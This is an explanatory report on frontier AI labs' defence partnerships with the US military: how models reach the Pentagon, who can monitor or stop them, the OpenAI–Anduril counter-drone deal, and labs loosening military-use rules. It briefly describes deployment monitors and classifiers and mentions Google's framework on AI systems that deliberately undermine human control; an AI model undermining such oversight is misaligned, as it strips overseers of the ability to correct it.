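# Defence partnerships at frontier AI labs and their effects on safety commitments and staff retention

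## What are these partnerships, and what could they change?

Frontier AI labs are the companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Through defence partnerships, they supply those models to the US military. Some partnerships are contracts with the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), and others run through a defence contractor or a cloud provider. The models are mostly large language models, which learn from very large bodies of text and can answer questions, write code and, with access to other software, carry out tasks in several steps. In a public statement in February 2026, Anthropic said the military used its model, Claude, for work including intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations.

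Most of these partnerships are recent. Anthropic announced in November 2024 that Claude would reach defence agencies through the contractor Palantir. By then, according to Maginative's *Anthropic, Palantir, and AWS Partner to Bring Claude AI Models*, Meta had already opened its Llama models to defence partners. A month later, OpenAI joined with the weapons company Anduril to work on defences against drones. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the Pentagon's central AI office made direct awards of $200 million to OpenAI in June 2025 and $200 million each to Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's company xAI in July. Fortune (2025) described each contract as worth "up to" $200 million, so these figures are maximums. Agreements for classified networks followed in 2026, as did a public break between the Pentagon and Anthropic over the limits on Claude's use.

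In the summer of 2024, Google DeepMind employees signed a letter opposing the company's work for military organisations, as Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* noted. It is harder to establish whether such work has also changed the labs' safety commitments or which staff stay to carry them out. The answer depends first on what a lab can still see and control once the military has its model.

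### Three routes to a military user

In a direct contract, the lab and the Pentagon deal with each other. OpenAI reached such an agreement for classified networks on 27 February 2026. The terms described here rest on the company's word, as given in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). By that account, OpenAI keeps a good deal of control. The model runs only in the cloud, never on equipment in the field. OpenAI operates the "safety stack", the protective software around the model, which includes classifiers (programs that screen inputs and outputs for forbidden uses). Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances take part in the work. OpenAI says this set-up lets it check for itself that nobody crosses its red lines (the uses it will not permit), and that it could end the contract if the government broke the terms. It does not say who keeps the record of users' prompts,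 how much of it OpenAI staff may read, or whether a classifier blocks a forbidden request or only flags it.

A defence contractor can also build a lab's model into its own product and sell that to the Pentagon. Two contractors that come up often are Palantir and Anduril. Palantir, led by its co-founder Alex Karp, makes software that helps government agencies analyse large amounts of complex data, and its AI Platform makes language models available inside that software. Anduril makes military hardware and software. Its main platform, Lattice, combines sensor data and directs drones, interceptors and other equipment. Both are young companies challenging the established arms makers. Nusca (2024), in *Palantir, Anduril, SpaceX, OpenAI could partner to bid for U.S. defense contracts*, relayed a Financial Times report that the two were in talks with OpenAI, SpaceX and others about joint bids against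 Lockheed Martin, Raytheon and Boeing.

Claude's deployment through Palantir is the standard example of the contractor route. According to TechPowerUp's *Anthropic and Palantir Partner to Bring Claude AI Models to AWS* (2024), the model ran inside Palantir's platform on Amazon's servers. The Decoder described this environment as cleared for data up to the "Secret" level.

Anthropic's later lawsuit against the Pentagon produced an unusually detailed public description of who controls what on this route. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the judge treated it as undisputed that Anthropic's part in deployment ends when it hands over the model. The company cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, alter the deployed model or shut it down. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, carries a monitor that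 records a risk score for prompts, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot intervene. The cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new model without Anthropic's supervision before it goes into use. On this route, Anthropic's usage policy, its published rules on what customers may do, is only a written promise by the contractor, and Anthropic would learn of a breach only if somebody else told it. These findings come largely from Anthropic's own evidence, which the government did not rebut.

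A lab does keep influence over the model before delivery, through training, and that point decided a second case. On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 that the Pentagon could treat Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). That finding shuts a vendor out of defence work. The majority reasoned that Anthropic admits to building restrictions into Claude, and that the Pentagon could reasonably fear more of them. The two rulings concerned different statutes, but their descriptions of the technology are consistent: Anthropic can shape the model's behaviour before delivery but cannot change it afterwards.

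On the cloud route, the Pentagon buys access to a model from the company that hosts it. In May 2024 Microsoft announced that it had put OpenAI's GPT-4 into a top-secret government cloud for Pentagon use, though the service still needed official accreditation (DefenseScoop, *Microsoft deploys GPT-4 large language model for Pentagon use*, 2024). By April 2025, Microsoft (2025) said its OpenAI service was authorised at every US government classification level. The top-secret cloud is air-gapped, meaning it has no internet connection, so OpenAI has no obvious way to monitor the traffic or switch the model off from outside. Any logs stay inside the closed network, and access to them depends on what Microsoft and the government have agreed. Because Microsoft operates the service, it is the company best placed to withdraw it.

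In practice the routes overlap. Claude reached the Pentagon through a contractor that relied on Amazon's cloud, while Anthropic also held a direct award. OpenAI's direct 2026 agreement also requires a cloud, and Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* cited a New York Times observation that OpenAI was not yet on the Amazon cloud that the government uses. Control therefore depends less on who holds the contract than on where the model runs and who operates the safeguards around it.

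### What "safety" covers

People on every side of this debate often use "safety" to mean different things. One is limits on what customers may do with a model, set by usage policies, red lines and the clauses of individual contracts. Another is a frontier safety framework, in which a lab publicly commits to test new models for dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, and to add safeguards or stop when a model reaches a stated threshold. A third is the lab's internal safety teams, who run those tests and study how models go wrong, along with their budget and their say over releases. The fourth is openness, meaning how much a lab publishes about its research and its risks and how freely its employees may talk about them.

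Staff retention is a fifth outcome, though it differs from the others because no lab promises that its employees will stay. It still affects the other outcomes, because a safety team that loses its senior people is weaker even if the lab's published framework has not changed.

A defence contract can change a lab's usage policy without changing its other safety practices. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that, as of January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for contractors serving the Pentagon had fewer restrictions than its commercial policy. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. The partnership almost certainly caused this difference, because the looser terms existed only for the military customer. But the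 terms govern what a customer may do with a finished model, so Anthropic could grant them without changing a threshold in its safety framework, moving anyone off a safety team or withholding a paper. Showing that any of those things also changed would require separate evidence.

OpenAI presents its safety researchers' involvement in the Pentagon's classified work as a protection, and it may well help protect limits on use. But it also takes time those researchers could have spent on other work. Whether the lost time is large or trivial depends on how many people are involved, which OpenAI does not say.

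### When does a contract count as a cause?

Even if a lab weakens a safety commitment soon after signing a defence contract, the contract may not be the cause. The order of events is only a first check, and it has to cover the negotiations, because pressure begins before a contract is signed. In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic that it must accept "all lawful uses" of Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's internal AI platform. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but refused to drop two, and by the end of February 2026 the talks had publicly collapsed. A search limited to changes after signing would miss that concession.

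The next check is what people said while they were deciding. The judge in California applied it to the Pentagon. The government's whole written case for treating Anthropic as a danger was a four-page memorandum dated 2 March 2026, after President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already announced their measures. Two days later its author, Under Secretary Emil Michael, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei about a contract draft, "I think we are very close here." The judge found this hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. The same check can be applied to the labs. An internal message that gives a military customer as the reason for a change is better evidence than a critic's reconstruction a year later or the company's own announcement, which is written for the public.

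Comparing these labs with others that took no military work would help, but hardly any large American developers are left in that group. Four of them won Pentagon awards within about a month of each other, and Meta had opened its models to defence users the year before. Researchers can still compare labs by how much military work they took and when they took it. Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI after March 2026 may help, since Anthropic was losing its Pentagon business while OpenAI gained some. But Anthropic's break with the Pentagon grew out of its refusal to give up its limits, so a later difference between the two companies may only reflect how they already differed. The break was also incomplete. In April 2026 Anthropic was discussing its new model, Mythos, with senior White House officials, and the court cited news reports that the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it.

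Commercial pressure is the hardest rival explanation to rule out. Labs compete for business customers and investors as well as for the Pentagon, and a looser commitment can help with all of them. At the time of the Anduril partnership, OpenAI was also changing from a nonprofit into a more conventional for-profit firm, as Axios noted, so any change in its conduct that winter could have at least two causes. The commercial one looks more likely given the sums involved, since a contract ceiling of $200 million is little more than a thousandth of the $157 billion that Nusca gave as OpenAI's valuation in December 2024.

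Yet the Pentagon can also threaten a lab's civilian income. On 27 February 2026 Hegseth declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, an order that the California court later held unlawful. Such a threat combines military and commercial pressure, and I doubt any test could separate the two.

### The evidence and its weak points

Policy texts are the easiest evidence to check because they are dated and a reader can compare the exact wording of old and new versions. Their main weakness is that the public version may not be the one that applies to the military. Anthropic, for example, has separate terms for Pentagon partners.

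Contract excerpts come closer to showing what binds the parties, but the company chooses which passages to publish. They can also go out of date quickly. OpenAI published the main clauses of its agreement on 28 February 2026 and had added new language on domestic surveillance by 2 March.

Court filings make public emails and internal memoranda that would otherwise stay private, and the opposing party has a strong incentive to challenge them. But the filings cover only the issues in dispute. In a lawsuit over usage limits and government retaliation, the parties have little reason to examine how a lab staffs its safety teams.

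Press reports are often the only source for private negotiations, and many rely on anonymous people with an interest in the outcome. Coverage of the Anthropic talks in January and February 2026 cited "people familiar with the matter" while the talks were still going on.

Two further kinds of evidence on retention are statements by former employees and workforce data, such as counts of arrivals and departures taken from professional profiles. A statement can give the reason for leaving directly, and a resignation counts as an attributed departure if the person publicly names military work. But people who leave quietly make no statement, some former employees may be under a non-disparagement clause (a contract term that forbids them to criticise the company), and those who do speak often have several complaints at once. Workforce data include the people who leave quietly but not anyone's reasons,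 so a researcher who quit over a drone contract looks the same as one who left for a better salary.

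## What did OpenAI and Anduril agree in 2024, and what came of it?

On 4 December 2024, Anduril and OpenAI announced that they would work together to use OpenAI's models in defences against drones. According to a Verge article quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Partners with Anduril, Leaving Some Employees Concerned Over Militarization of AI*, it was OpenAI's first partnership with a defence contractor. Neither company has published the agreement, so the public knows its terms only from a short press release and spokespeople's remarks to reporters. Courtney Albon of the defence publication C4ISRNET noted that the companies did not disclose whether the deal included any funding.

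### What the companies announced

OpenAI and Anduril said they aimed to improve counter-drone systems, in particular their ability to "detect, assess and respond" to dangerous objects in the air in real time. OpenAI would contribute its models, and Anduril its defence equipment and its Lattice platform. The full release is in ASDNews' *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership*.

In their release, the companies mention GPT-4o, a general model that handles text, images and sound, and o1, which OpenAI designed to reason at length before it answers. They give these only as examples of what OpenAI makes and do not commit to particular models. Engadget's *OpenAI signs deal with Palmer Luckey’s Anduril to develop military AI* reported that the partners would combine these models with Anduril's systems, which is a natural reading but firmer than the release's wording supports.

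They were equally cautious about what the models would do, saying only that they would "explore" how AI could pull together urgent data, reduce the load on human operators and improve their situational awareness. An Anduril spokesperson quoted in Defense One's *Can OpenAI power military drone defenses* went slightly further, saying that OpenAI's tools, once added to Lattice, would help operators assess drone threats faster and more accurately. Defense One also said the partnership might be linked to a $100 million Pentagon contract that Anduril had just won for software to gather and organise battlefield data.

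The companies said the models would be trained on Anduril's library of data on drone threats and counter-drone operations. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Partners With Anduril to Build AI for Anti-Drone Systems* (2024) described this as OpenAI using the data to train its software for these defence systems, which suggests a special version rather than a change to the models the public uses. Engineers usually make such a version by fine-tuning, which means continuing to train a finished model on a smaller set of specialised examples. The companies have not said what the library contains, whether OpenAI may reuse the data elsewhere, or who would hold the fine-tuned model. The last omission is important because, as Anthropic's experience with Palantir showed, a lab that hands over a model may have no way to see what the military does with it.

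The release addresses oversight in a short paragraph at the end. The companies cite a shared commitment to AI safety and ethics, and they promise "robust oversight" and "technically-informed protocols" that emphasise trust and accountability. They do not name an overseer, describe any test a model must pass before use, or mention any right for OpenAI to inspect or stop a deployment. The contract may contain such terms, but OpenAI disclosed far more about its 2026 agreement with the Pentagon.

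The companies also go well beyond drones in the release, presenting their work as part of a race with China and saying they want the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to have the most advanced AI available. Anduril's chief executive, Brian Schimpf, spoke of filling urgent gaps in air defence around the world.

### Where a language model could fit in a drone defence

Neither company has said at what stage of an engagement an OpenAI model would be used. They have spoken only in general terms about data, workload and awareness, so any more detailed account has to be inferred from how counter-drone systems operate.

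If a small drone flies towards a base at 25 metres per second (90 kilometres an hour) and the base's radar first detects it 2.5 kilometres away, the defenders have 100 seconds before it arrives.

Detection comes first, and it is hard because a small drone returns a faint radar echo, much like a large bird's, and a drone on a preset route may send no radio signal for a receiver to pick up. Software has to separate real objects from noise many times a second. A large language model is far too slow for this, and specialised signal-processing programs already do it. The companies included detection among the abilities they wanted to improve, and OpenAI's engineers could conceivably help Anduril train a better detector, but that would be a different sort of model from GPT-4o or o1.

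The system then tracks the object by linking detections into a path. It predicts where the drone should be a moment later, compares the prediction with the next measurement, and moves its estimate part of the way towards that measurement, depending on how reliable the sensor is. It must also work out whether a dot on the radar and a shape on a camera are the same drone. All this is continuous arithmetic, and using a language model for it would only add delay and mistakes.

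Identification is a more promising use for a language model. The object might be a bird, a hobbyist's drone, a friendly drone, a hostile one or a light aircraft with a pilot. A small program trained on images can make a first guess, but identifying the object often requires other kinds of information. A neighbouring unit may have sent a message that it was launching a drone, or an intelligence report from the previous day may describe a new type. A language model could process all of this and give the operator a one-line summary, for example that the object matches the reported type and no friendly flight is due. This use closely matches the companies' wording. It is also risky, because language models sometimes produce fluent but false statements, and an operator with a minute left has little time to check them. Defense One noted that researchers had already warned about the accuracy of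 such models in military settings.

Next, someone has to decide whether to watch the drone, jam it, shoot it down or hold fire. The operator must consider the rules for using force, friendly aircraft nearby, where debris would fall and how many interceptors remain. A language model could set out the options, supply the relevant rule or rank several drones by urgency. That would make it a decision-support system, software that proposes options while a human chooses. But the human has less real choice when time is short. If ten drones arrive together, the same 100 seconds allow only ten seconds for each, and the operator will probably accept most of the software's ranking. The model could then have a large influence on who or what comes under fire without any formal authority to decide.

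To stop the drone, the defenders may use a jammer, a gun or an interceptor such as Anduril's Roadrunner. An interceptor has to correct its course many times a second as its target moves. o1 could take many seconds to produce a single answer, and the drone travels 25 metres every second, so a language model has no sensible role in steering an interceptor. It could help afterwards by drafting the report or searching the logs to find out why a shot missed. This is probably the safest use because people have time to catch errors.

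Anduril had automated much of this sequence before it partnered with OpenAI. In a demonstration around the time of the deal, a sentry tower recognised a distant truck as a possible threat and marked it on a screen. Lattice then prompted the operator to choose whether to send a surveillance drone, and after one click the drone flew itself. The operator's remaining work is mostly to understand the situation and approve an action. A language model would be most useful for these tasks, but they are also where its errors would matter most.

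Models the size of GPT-4o normally need a data centre, so a remote base using one would depend on a communications link that an enemy could jam. Anduril could avoid this by running a smaller model on its own equipment, but OpenAI would then find the model much harder to monitor. OpenAI counts the cloud-only rule in its 2026 Pentagon agreement as a safeguard, but the companies have announced no such restriction for the Anduril work.

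### Staff objections and management's reply

Some OpenAI employees objected within hours of the announcement. The Washington Post saw messages from an internal company forum, and the long extracts from its report on Slashdot are the fullest account of them. Employees asked management to be more open about the deal. They also asked how OpenAI could prevent Anduril systems using its technology from being used against piloted aircraft, and how it could stop the military from using them in other ways. One worker thought the company was playing down what it means to do business with a weapons manufacturer. Another worried about the company's reputation. Someone also wrote that defensive uses still militarise AI, and that Skynet, the system that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, also began as an air defence system.

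Executives quickly acknowledged the concerns and said that the work covered only defensive systems meant to save American lives. They also argued that democratically elected governments should have the best technology available, since authoritarian governments would not hold back from military AI. Military projects, they added, could let OpenAI help the US government understand AI and prepare for its use by adversaries. Some workers replied that the United States sells weapons to authoritarian allies.

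Other employees supported the deal and were grateful that the company allowed the discussion. OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said the company had held feedback sessions on its national security work in recent months and planned more. OpenAI also said its policy team had vetted the project.

The extracts do not show how many people objected, or how many of them worked on safety. They do show that employees asked what would prevent other uses of the technology, and that executives answered mainly by saying the work was meant to save lives. An engineer could accept that purpose and still want an answer to the question. If management described any technical or contractual safeguard on the forum, the published extracts do not include it. It is also unclear what the policy team checked. Its approval suggests that someone compared the project with OpenAI's rules, but that is different from testing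 how a model behaves when an operator has seconds to act.

### Does "defensive" settle the matter?

OpenAI removed its explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024, but its policy still prohibited using its models to develop or use weapons. According to Engadget, an OpenAI spokesperson told the Post that the Anduril deal complied with the policy because it focused on systems that defend against pilotless aerial threats. The company added that the partnership did not cover other uses.

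This argument rests largely on the targets being pilotless, which makes a real moral difference. When an interception goes as planned, it destroys a machine and may save the people below. Albon noted that attackers had used armed drones against US and allied forces in the Middle East and Ukraine. Someone who opposes letting AI help kill people could consistently support this work.

It is less clear that the work fell outside a ban on weapons, because an interceptor that destroys a drone is a weapon even when used in defence. OpenAI could have meant that its rule had an unstated exception for defence, or that a model which only informs an operator is not "using" a weapon. The second reading is easier to defend for a model that summarises reports than for one that ranks targets. OpenAI has not publicly said which reading it relied on.

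The press release also makes the limit look less firm than the spokesperson did. The companies said US and allied forces faced danger from both drones and "legacy manned platforms", meaning older crewed aircraft. This may only be background, because the next sentence is about counter-drone systems. But nothing in the release rules out use against crewed aircraft, and Schimpf spoke of air defence in general.

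Anduril's drone data would probably be of limited help against crewed aircraft, because a helicopter looks very different from a small drone on radar and on camera. OpenAI's contribution there might also be small, since air defence crews have tracked crewed aircraft for decades without language models. But software that summarises reports and proposes options would work in much the same way whatever object was being tracked. The employees' worry therefore applies most strongly to the kind of work a language model is most likely to do.

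Misidentification is a more direct problem, because the operator of a counter-drone system must correctly establish that nobody is aboard the target. If a model misreads a flight plan, the system could fire at an aircraft with a crew. Better identification would also prevent such mistakes, which is a good argument for the project, but the companies have published no test evidence to support it.

Outside critics, including Heidy Khlaaf, have made the broader objection that tools for defence can also be used for attack. Khlaaf is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society. According to *How AI safety took a backseat to military money*, an interview with her, she was a senior systems safety engineer at OpenAI from late 2020 to mid-2021, while the company was working out how to assess the risks of its coding tool, Codex. In systems safety engineering,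 an assessment applies to a particular use in a particular setting, so if the military moves a system to a different mission, the earlier assessment no longer shows that it is safe.

Anduril's business gives this objection some force. The Decoder's *OpenAI leadership defends military use of AI against internal criticism* pointed out that the company also develops autonomous drones capable of lethal attacks. Lattice can direct drones as well as stop them, and a summary of airborne objects is useful to attackers as well as defenders. Records of how drones are caught would also be useful to anyone designing drones to evade defences. An unmodified counter-drone system can also support an offensive by protecting advancing troops.

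OpenAI could fairly reply that this is true of almost any useful technology, and that a supplier can only agree to some uses and refuse others. A contract that limited Anduril to counter-drone work would be a real constraint. But outsiders cannot see the clause, and even employees with access to the company's internal forum had to ask how it would work.

The limit also applied only to the Anduril deal. In February 2026, Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reported that OpenAI had partnered with two defence technology companies in a Pentagon competition to develop voice-controlled drone swarms. Two unnamed people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI's technology would only turn commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions, and would have no part in operating the swarm, integrating weapons or choosing targets. Even so, these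 drones were for the US military to use, so fourteen months after the Anduril announcement, OpenAI's drone work was no longer limited to defending against enemy drones.

### Lattice grew, but OpenAI's part is hard to find

Anduril was already a substantial Pentagon supplier when it signed with OpenAI. It had recently announced a $250 million contract to deliver 500 Roadrunner systems, and the $100 million software contract was to give every service and combatant command access to Lattice's networking capability over three years, according to Albon.

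The Army then gave Lattice a much larger role in counter-drone work. On 15 October 2025, it announced that Anduril had won a competition for counter-drone fire control, the software that works out how to engage a target and with what. *Army, DIU Select Anduril to Advance Next-Generation Counter-UAS Fire Control Capabilities* (Ames, 2025) said the Army would continue to refine the technology with the company. In a 10 November release carried by ASDNews, *Anduril Selected for US Army's Integrated Battle Command System Maneuver Program* (2025), Anduril said Lattice would automate fire control and let one operator handle several threats at once. Anduril also said that, in a seven-day trial at Yuma Proving Ground, an Army test site in Arizona, it had connected an unfamiliar sensor and weapon within hours and brought down all four targets. Four targets are too few to establish reliability, because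 a system that hit only half the time would still bring down all four in one trial in sixteen.

In March 2026, the Army signed an agreement with Anduril worth up to $20 billion over as long as ten years. The agreement only sets terms on which federal buyers can order the company's products. Breaking Defense's *Army awards Anduril counter-drone task order* (2026) quoted Anduril's president, Matthew Steckman, as saying "There's no money attached to it". Fortune (2026) reported that the agreement also combined roughly 120 to 130 existing orders. The first new order was for $87 million, less than half of one per cent of the ceiling, and it made Lattice the command software for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force.

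That order also broadened the range of users. The task force's own account, *Joint Interagency Task Force spearheads contract, unifies drone defenses* (Scher, 2026), described a common system through which military personnel and federal agents would share data and coordinate their responses. In December 2024, Anduril and OpenAI had spoken mainly of protecting US and allied military personnel. If OpenAI's models did become part of Lattice, any limit on their use would now have to hold across more agencies and more kinds of work. In September 2026, *What's unique about Northcom's Falcon Peak 26.2 counter-drone exercise* (Vincent, 2026) reported that Lattice was a new element in a series of counter-drone demonstrations run by Northern Command, which is responsible for defending the US homeland.

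There is no public evidence that the military has fielded an OpenAI model in Lattice. OpenAI's name does not appear in the Army's October 2025 notice, Anduril's November release, the task force's account of the 2026 agreement or Breaking Defense's report on the first order. Anduril's growth since 2024 is therefore not evidence that the joint project succeeded or failed, and it would be a mistake to count any of the $20 billion as the value of OpenAI's work.

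This silence is weak evidence that the project did not lead to a deployment. Anduril eagerly promotes Lattice's features and publicized its connection with OpenAI in 2024, so one might expect it to announce a successful deployment. The companies had also promised only to explore possible uses, and such projects often go no further than a prototype. But military customers may keep a system's components secret, and a model that helps analysts search old logs would hardly merit an announcement. The project most likely stayed experimental or ended up in supporting work away from live engagements, though an unannounced deployment remains possible.

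### Did anyone resign over it?

Press coverage of the deal does not name anyone who resigned because of it. The closest case is Caitlin Kalinowski, who joined OpenAI a month before the announcement and resigned in March 2026. However, Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026) reported that her concerns were about the company's later agreement with the Pentagon.

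The lack of known resignations is weak evidence that nobody left over Anduril. Most of the detailed reporting on staff reactions appeared within days of the announcement, when even determined objectors might still have been looking for another job or hoping to change the company's decision. Reporters had little reason to check months later who had left. Someone who left in 2025 could have done so partly because of the deal without saying so publicly. Objectors may also have stayed because they accepted management's assurances, or because they disliked the deal but not enough to quit. The forum messages don't show which of these happened, since they record only what people thought on the first day.

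## Did the labs loosen their public rules on military use before or after the contracts?

The labs loosened their rules before the contracts, although OpenAI, Meta and Google already had some involvement in defence work when they did so. OpenAI's usage policy had permitted some military work for almost eleven months when the company signed with Anduril in December 2024. Anthropic, Meta and Google also loosened their rules before the Pentagon made its large awards to AI labs in mid-2025.

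### OpenAI's ban on "military and warfare"

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI prohibited activity with a high risk of physical harm, including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". That day, it rewrote the rule to tell users not to harm themselves or others, giving "develop or use weapons" as an example but no longer mentioning the military. OpenAI did not announce the deletion. Its spokesperson Niko Felix told The Intercept, in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024), that the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember and apply.

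On its own, that explanation is unconvincing. "Military and warfare" was already easy to remember and apply, and Felix would not say whether the new rule covered all military use. He then gave a more specific reason for the change, that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, including cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In a longer version of the statement, printed by Army Technology, OpenAI said it was "already working" with DARPA to help secure open-source software and that it was unclear whether the old ban allowed this. The DARPA project therefore almost certainly began before OpenAI removed the ban.

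On paper, OpenAI gave up a major restriction, since the old wording barred it from signing with Anduril or taking a Pentagon contract, even for defensive purposes. In practice, the ban already had gaps. The Intercept asked OpenAI in 2023 whether it would enforce the ban and got no clear answer, and it found signs that military personnel were using customised versions of ChatGPT for paperwork. The Pentagon could also reach OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, where different policies applied, according to TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people and civilians*. The old rule mainly restricted OpenAI's own sales, and the company removed that restriction.

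### Anthropic and Meta made exceptions

Anthropic kept its general rules and wrote exceptions to them. It rewrote its usage policy in May 2024. The changes listed in *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024) included permission for police in more countries to use Claude for tasks such as summarising documents, but no military exception. *Expanding access to Claude for government*, published by late June, said that selected government agencies could use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis. Anthropic's examples were fighting human trafficking, finding covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and giving early warning of military action so that diplomats could try to prevent it. The bans on disinformation, censorship, malicious cyber operations and the design or use of weapons stayed. The exceptions covered only models at the second level of Anthropic's own scale of dangerous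 capabilities.

In the same announcement, Anthropic said that two Claude models were now available in Amazon's marketplace for US intelligence agencies. It said the exceptions were meant to adapt its terms to government customers.

This first exception was narrow and public, but it also established that Anthropic would settle some limits in individual contracts, which allowed more than the public pages suggest. The California court found that by January 2026 the terms for Pentagon contractors allowed offensive cyber operations. Yet Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025), in force from 15 September, had added public prohibitions on cyber misuse. As late as March 2026, its help page *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) gave foreign intelligence analysis as the only example of an exception and listed malicious cyber operations among the uses that remained banned. The contract terms and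 the help page do not necessarily conflict, since Anthropic may not regard an authorised military operation as "malicious", but a reader of the page would not have learned that offensive cyber work was allowed.

Meta's exception was much wider. Its acceptable use policy for Llama prohibited uses related to "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, [and] espionage", as quoted by NDTV. In November 2024 Meta exempted US defence agencies and their contractors. Its president of global affairs announced the exemption in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024), which named fourteen partner companies, including Anduril, Palantir and Lockheed Martin, but did not mention the ban. Meta made the exemption public only after some partners had begun work. Scale AI, for example, was already fine-tuning Llama for planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities.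 *Meta now allows military agencies to access its AI software* (Assaad, 2024) argued that the decision appeared to contravene Meta's own policy. Meta could answer that a company may waive its own licence terms.

Anyone can download Llama, Meta's open model, and run it on their own machines, where Meta cannot see what they do with it. A foreign army could therefore ignore the licence's ban on military use, but a company like Lockheed Martin could not safely do so, because it has lawyers, auditors and a reputation to protect. The ban mostly restrained law-abiding American contractors. When Meta exempted them, it removed most of the ban's effect, although it lost little control over the technology because it had little to begin with.

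Clegg also wrote that countries using AI for national security are responsible for doing so ethically and in line with international law. That leaves the choice of uses largely to the government. About a year later, the Pentagon demanded a similar arrangement from Anthropic, covering "all lawful uses".

### Google's two promises

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI lab, in 2014. TIME reported that the lab's leaders got Google to promise never to use their technology for military or surveillance purposes. According to The Verge, Demis Hassabis, who still runs the lab, told Wired in 2015 that the terms of the sale restricted how Google could use DeepMind's technology. The promise was broader than any other lab's rules, but Google never published it as a policy, so outsiders had no text they could use to hold the company to it.

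The loss of DeepMind's restriction on military use was the largest of the changes described here. It happened in stages, without any announcement. DeepMind's leaders had hoped an independent ethics board would govern the use of their technology, but the board met once, and Google then replaced it with the company-wide AI Principles. DeepMind's leaders tried and failed to win more autonomy in 2021, and in 2023 Google merged the lab with its other AI team, Google Brain. By 2024, TIME reported, Google's cloud business was selling products that contained DeepMind technology to militaries, including Israel's.

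Google's AI Principles were weaker from the start. Google adopted them in 2018, after staff protested over a Pentagon project called Maven. It said it would not pursue weapons or other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or "directly facilitate" their injury. That wording might have allowed an interceptor that only destroys drones. Google also ruled out surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms", but said in the same text that it would continue working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. Fortune (2018) pointed out that Google had not explained which weapons had injury as their "principal purpose", or whose norms it meant.

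On 4 February 2025, Google loosened its limits on military use by removing the list of applications it would not pursue. It instead promised "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to align its work with users' goals, social responsibility and widely accepted principles of international law and human rights (Jersey Evening Post, *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons*, 2025). Hassabis and another executive explained the change the same day in *Responsible AI*. In that post, Google also announced an expanded frontier safety framework, with new material on preventing model theft and on AI systems that deliberately undermine human control.

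Google gave up its one published commitment to refuse certain work, such as software for choosing human targets. The immediate loss was small because Google was already selling to militaries. As recently as June 2024, DeepMind's chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, assured staff that the lab would not design or deploy AI for weaponry or mass surveillance. Google's ordinary terms of service remain, and TIME quoted a clause in them against violence that can cause death or serious injury. But Google employees told TIME that the company has little insight into what government customers do on its cloud, so it may be unable to tell whether they comply.

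### What the dates show

The table lists each rule change alongside the lab's nearest defence deal and the Pentagon awards of mid-2025, which were worth up to $200 million each.

| Lab | Change | Date of change | Nearest defence deal | Mid-2025 award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | The 2014 promise against military use lapsed | Gradually, by 2024 | Google's cloud sales to militaries | See Google |
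| OpenAI | Dropped the ban on "military and warfare"; kept a ban on weapons | 10 January 2024 | DARPA cyber project, already under way; Anduril, 4 December 2024 | 16 June 2025 |
| Anthropic | Allowed selected agencies to do foreign intelligence analysis | By late June 2024 | Intelligence marketplace listing, same announcement; Palantir, November 2024 | 14 July 2025 |
| Meta | Exempted US defence agencies and contractors from its military ban | November 2024 | Fourteen partner companies, same announcement | None |
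| Google | Removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance | 4 February 2025 | Existing military cloud contracts | 14 July 2025 |

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) made the awards. CDAO (2025) said that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI would develop "agentic AI workflows", systems that carry out tasks in several steps, for a range of missions. The contracts' maximum values were much larger than the first payments. OpenAI received $2 million up front, one per cent of its maximum, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI bags $200M Pentagon contract to explore defense industry AI applications* (2025).

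OpenAI (2025) described its contract mainly as administrative work, such as improving service members' access to healthcare, along with cyber defence. It said every use had to comply with its usage policies. According to the Pentagon's contract notice, which SiliconANGLE quoted, the work covered "both warfighting and enterprise domains". OpenAI could not have accepted that scope under its old ban, but it could under the new one, provided that nobody used the models to develop or use weapons.

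None of these labs waited until it had won an award to loosen its public rules. The timing alone doesn't show whether a lab changed its rules to win contracts or changed its mind on principle and found customers later, because in either case a company that bans military use has to lift the ban before it can sell to the military.

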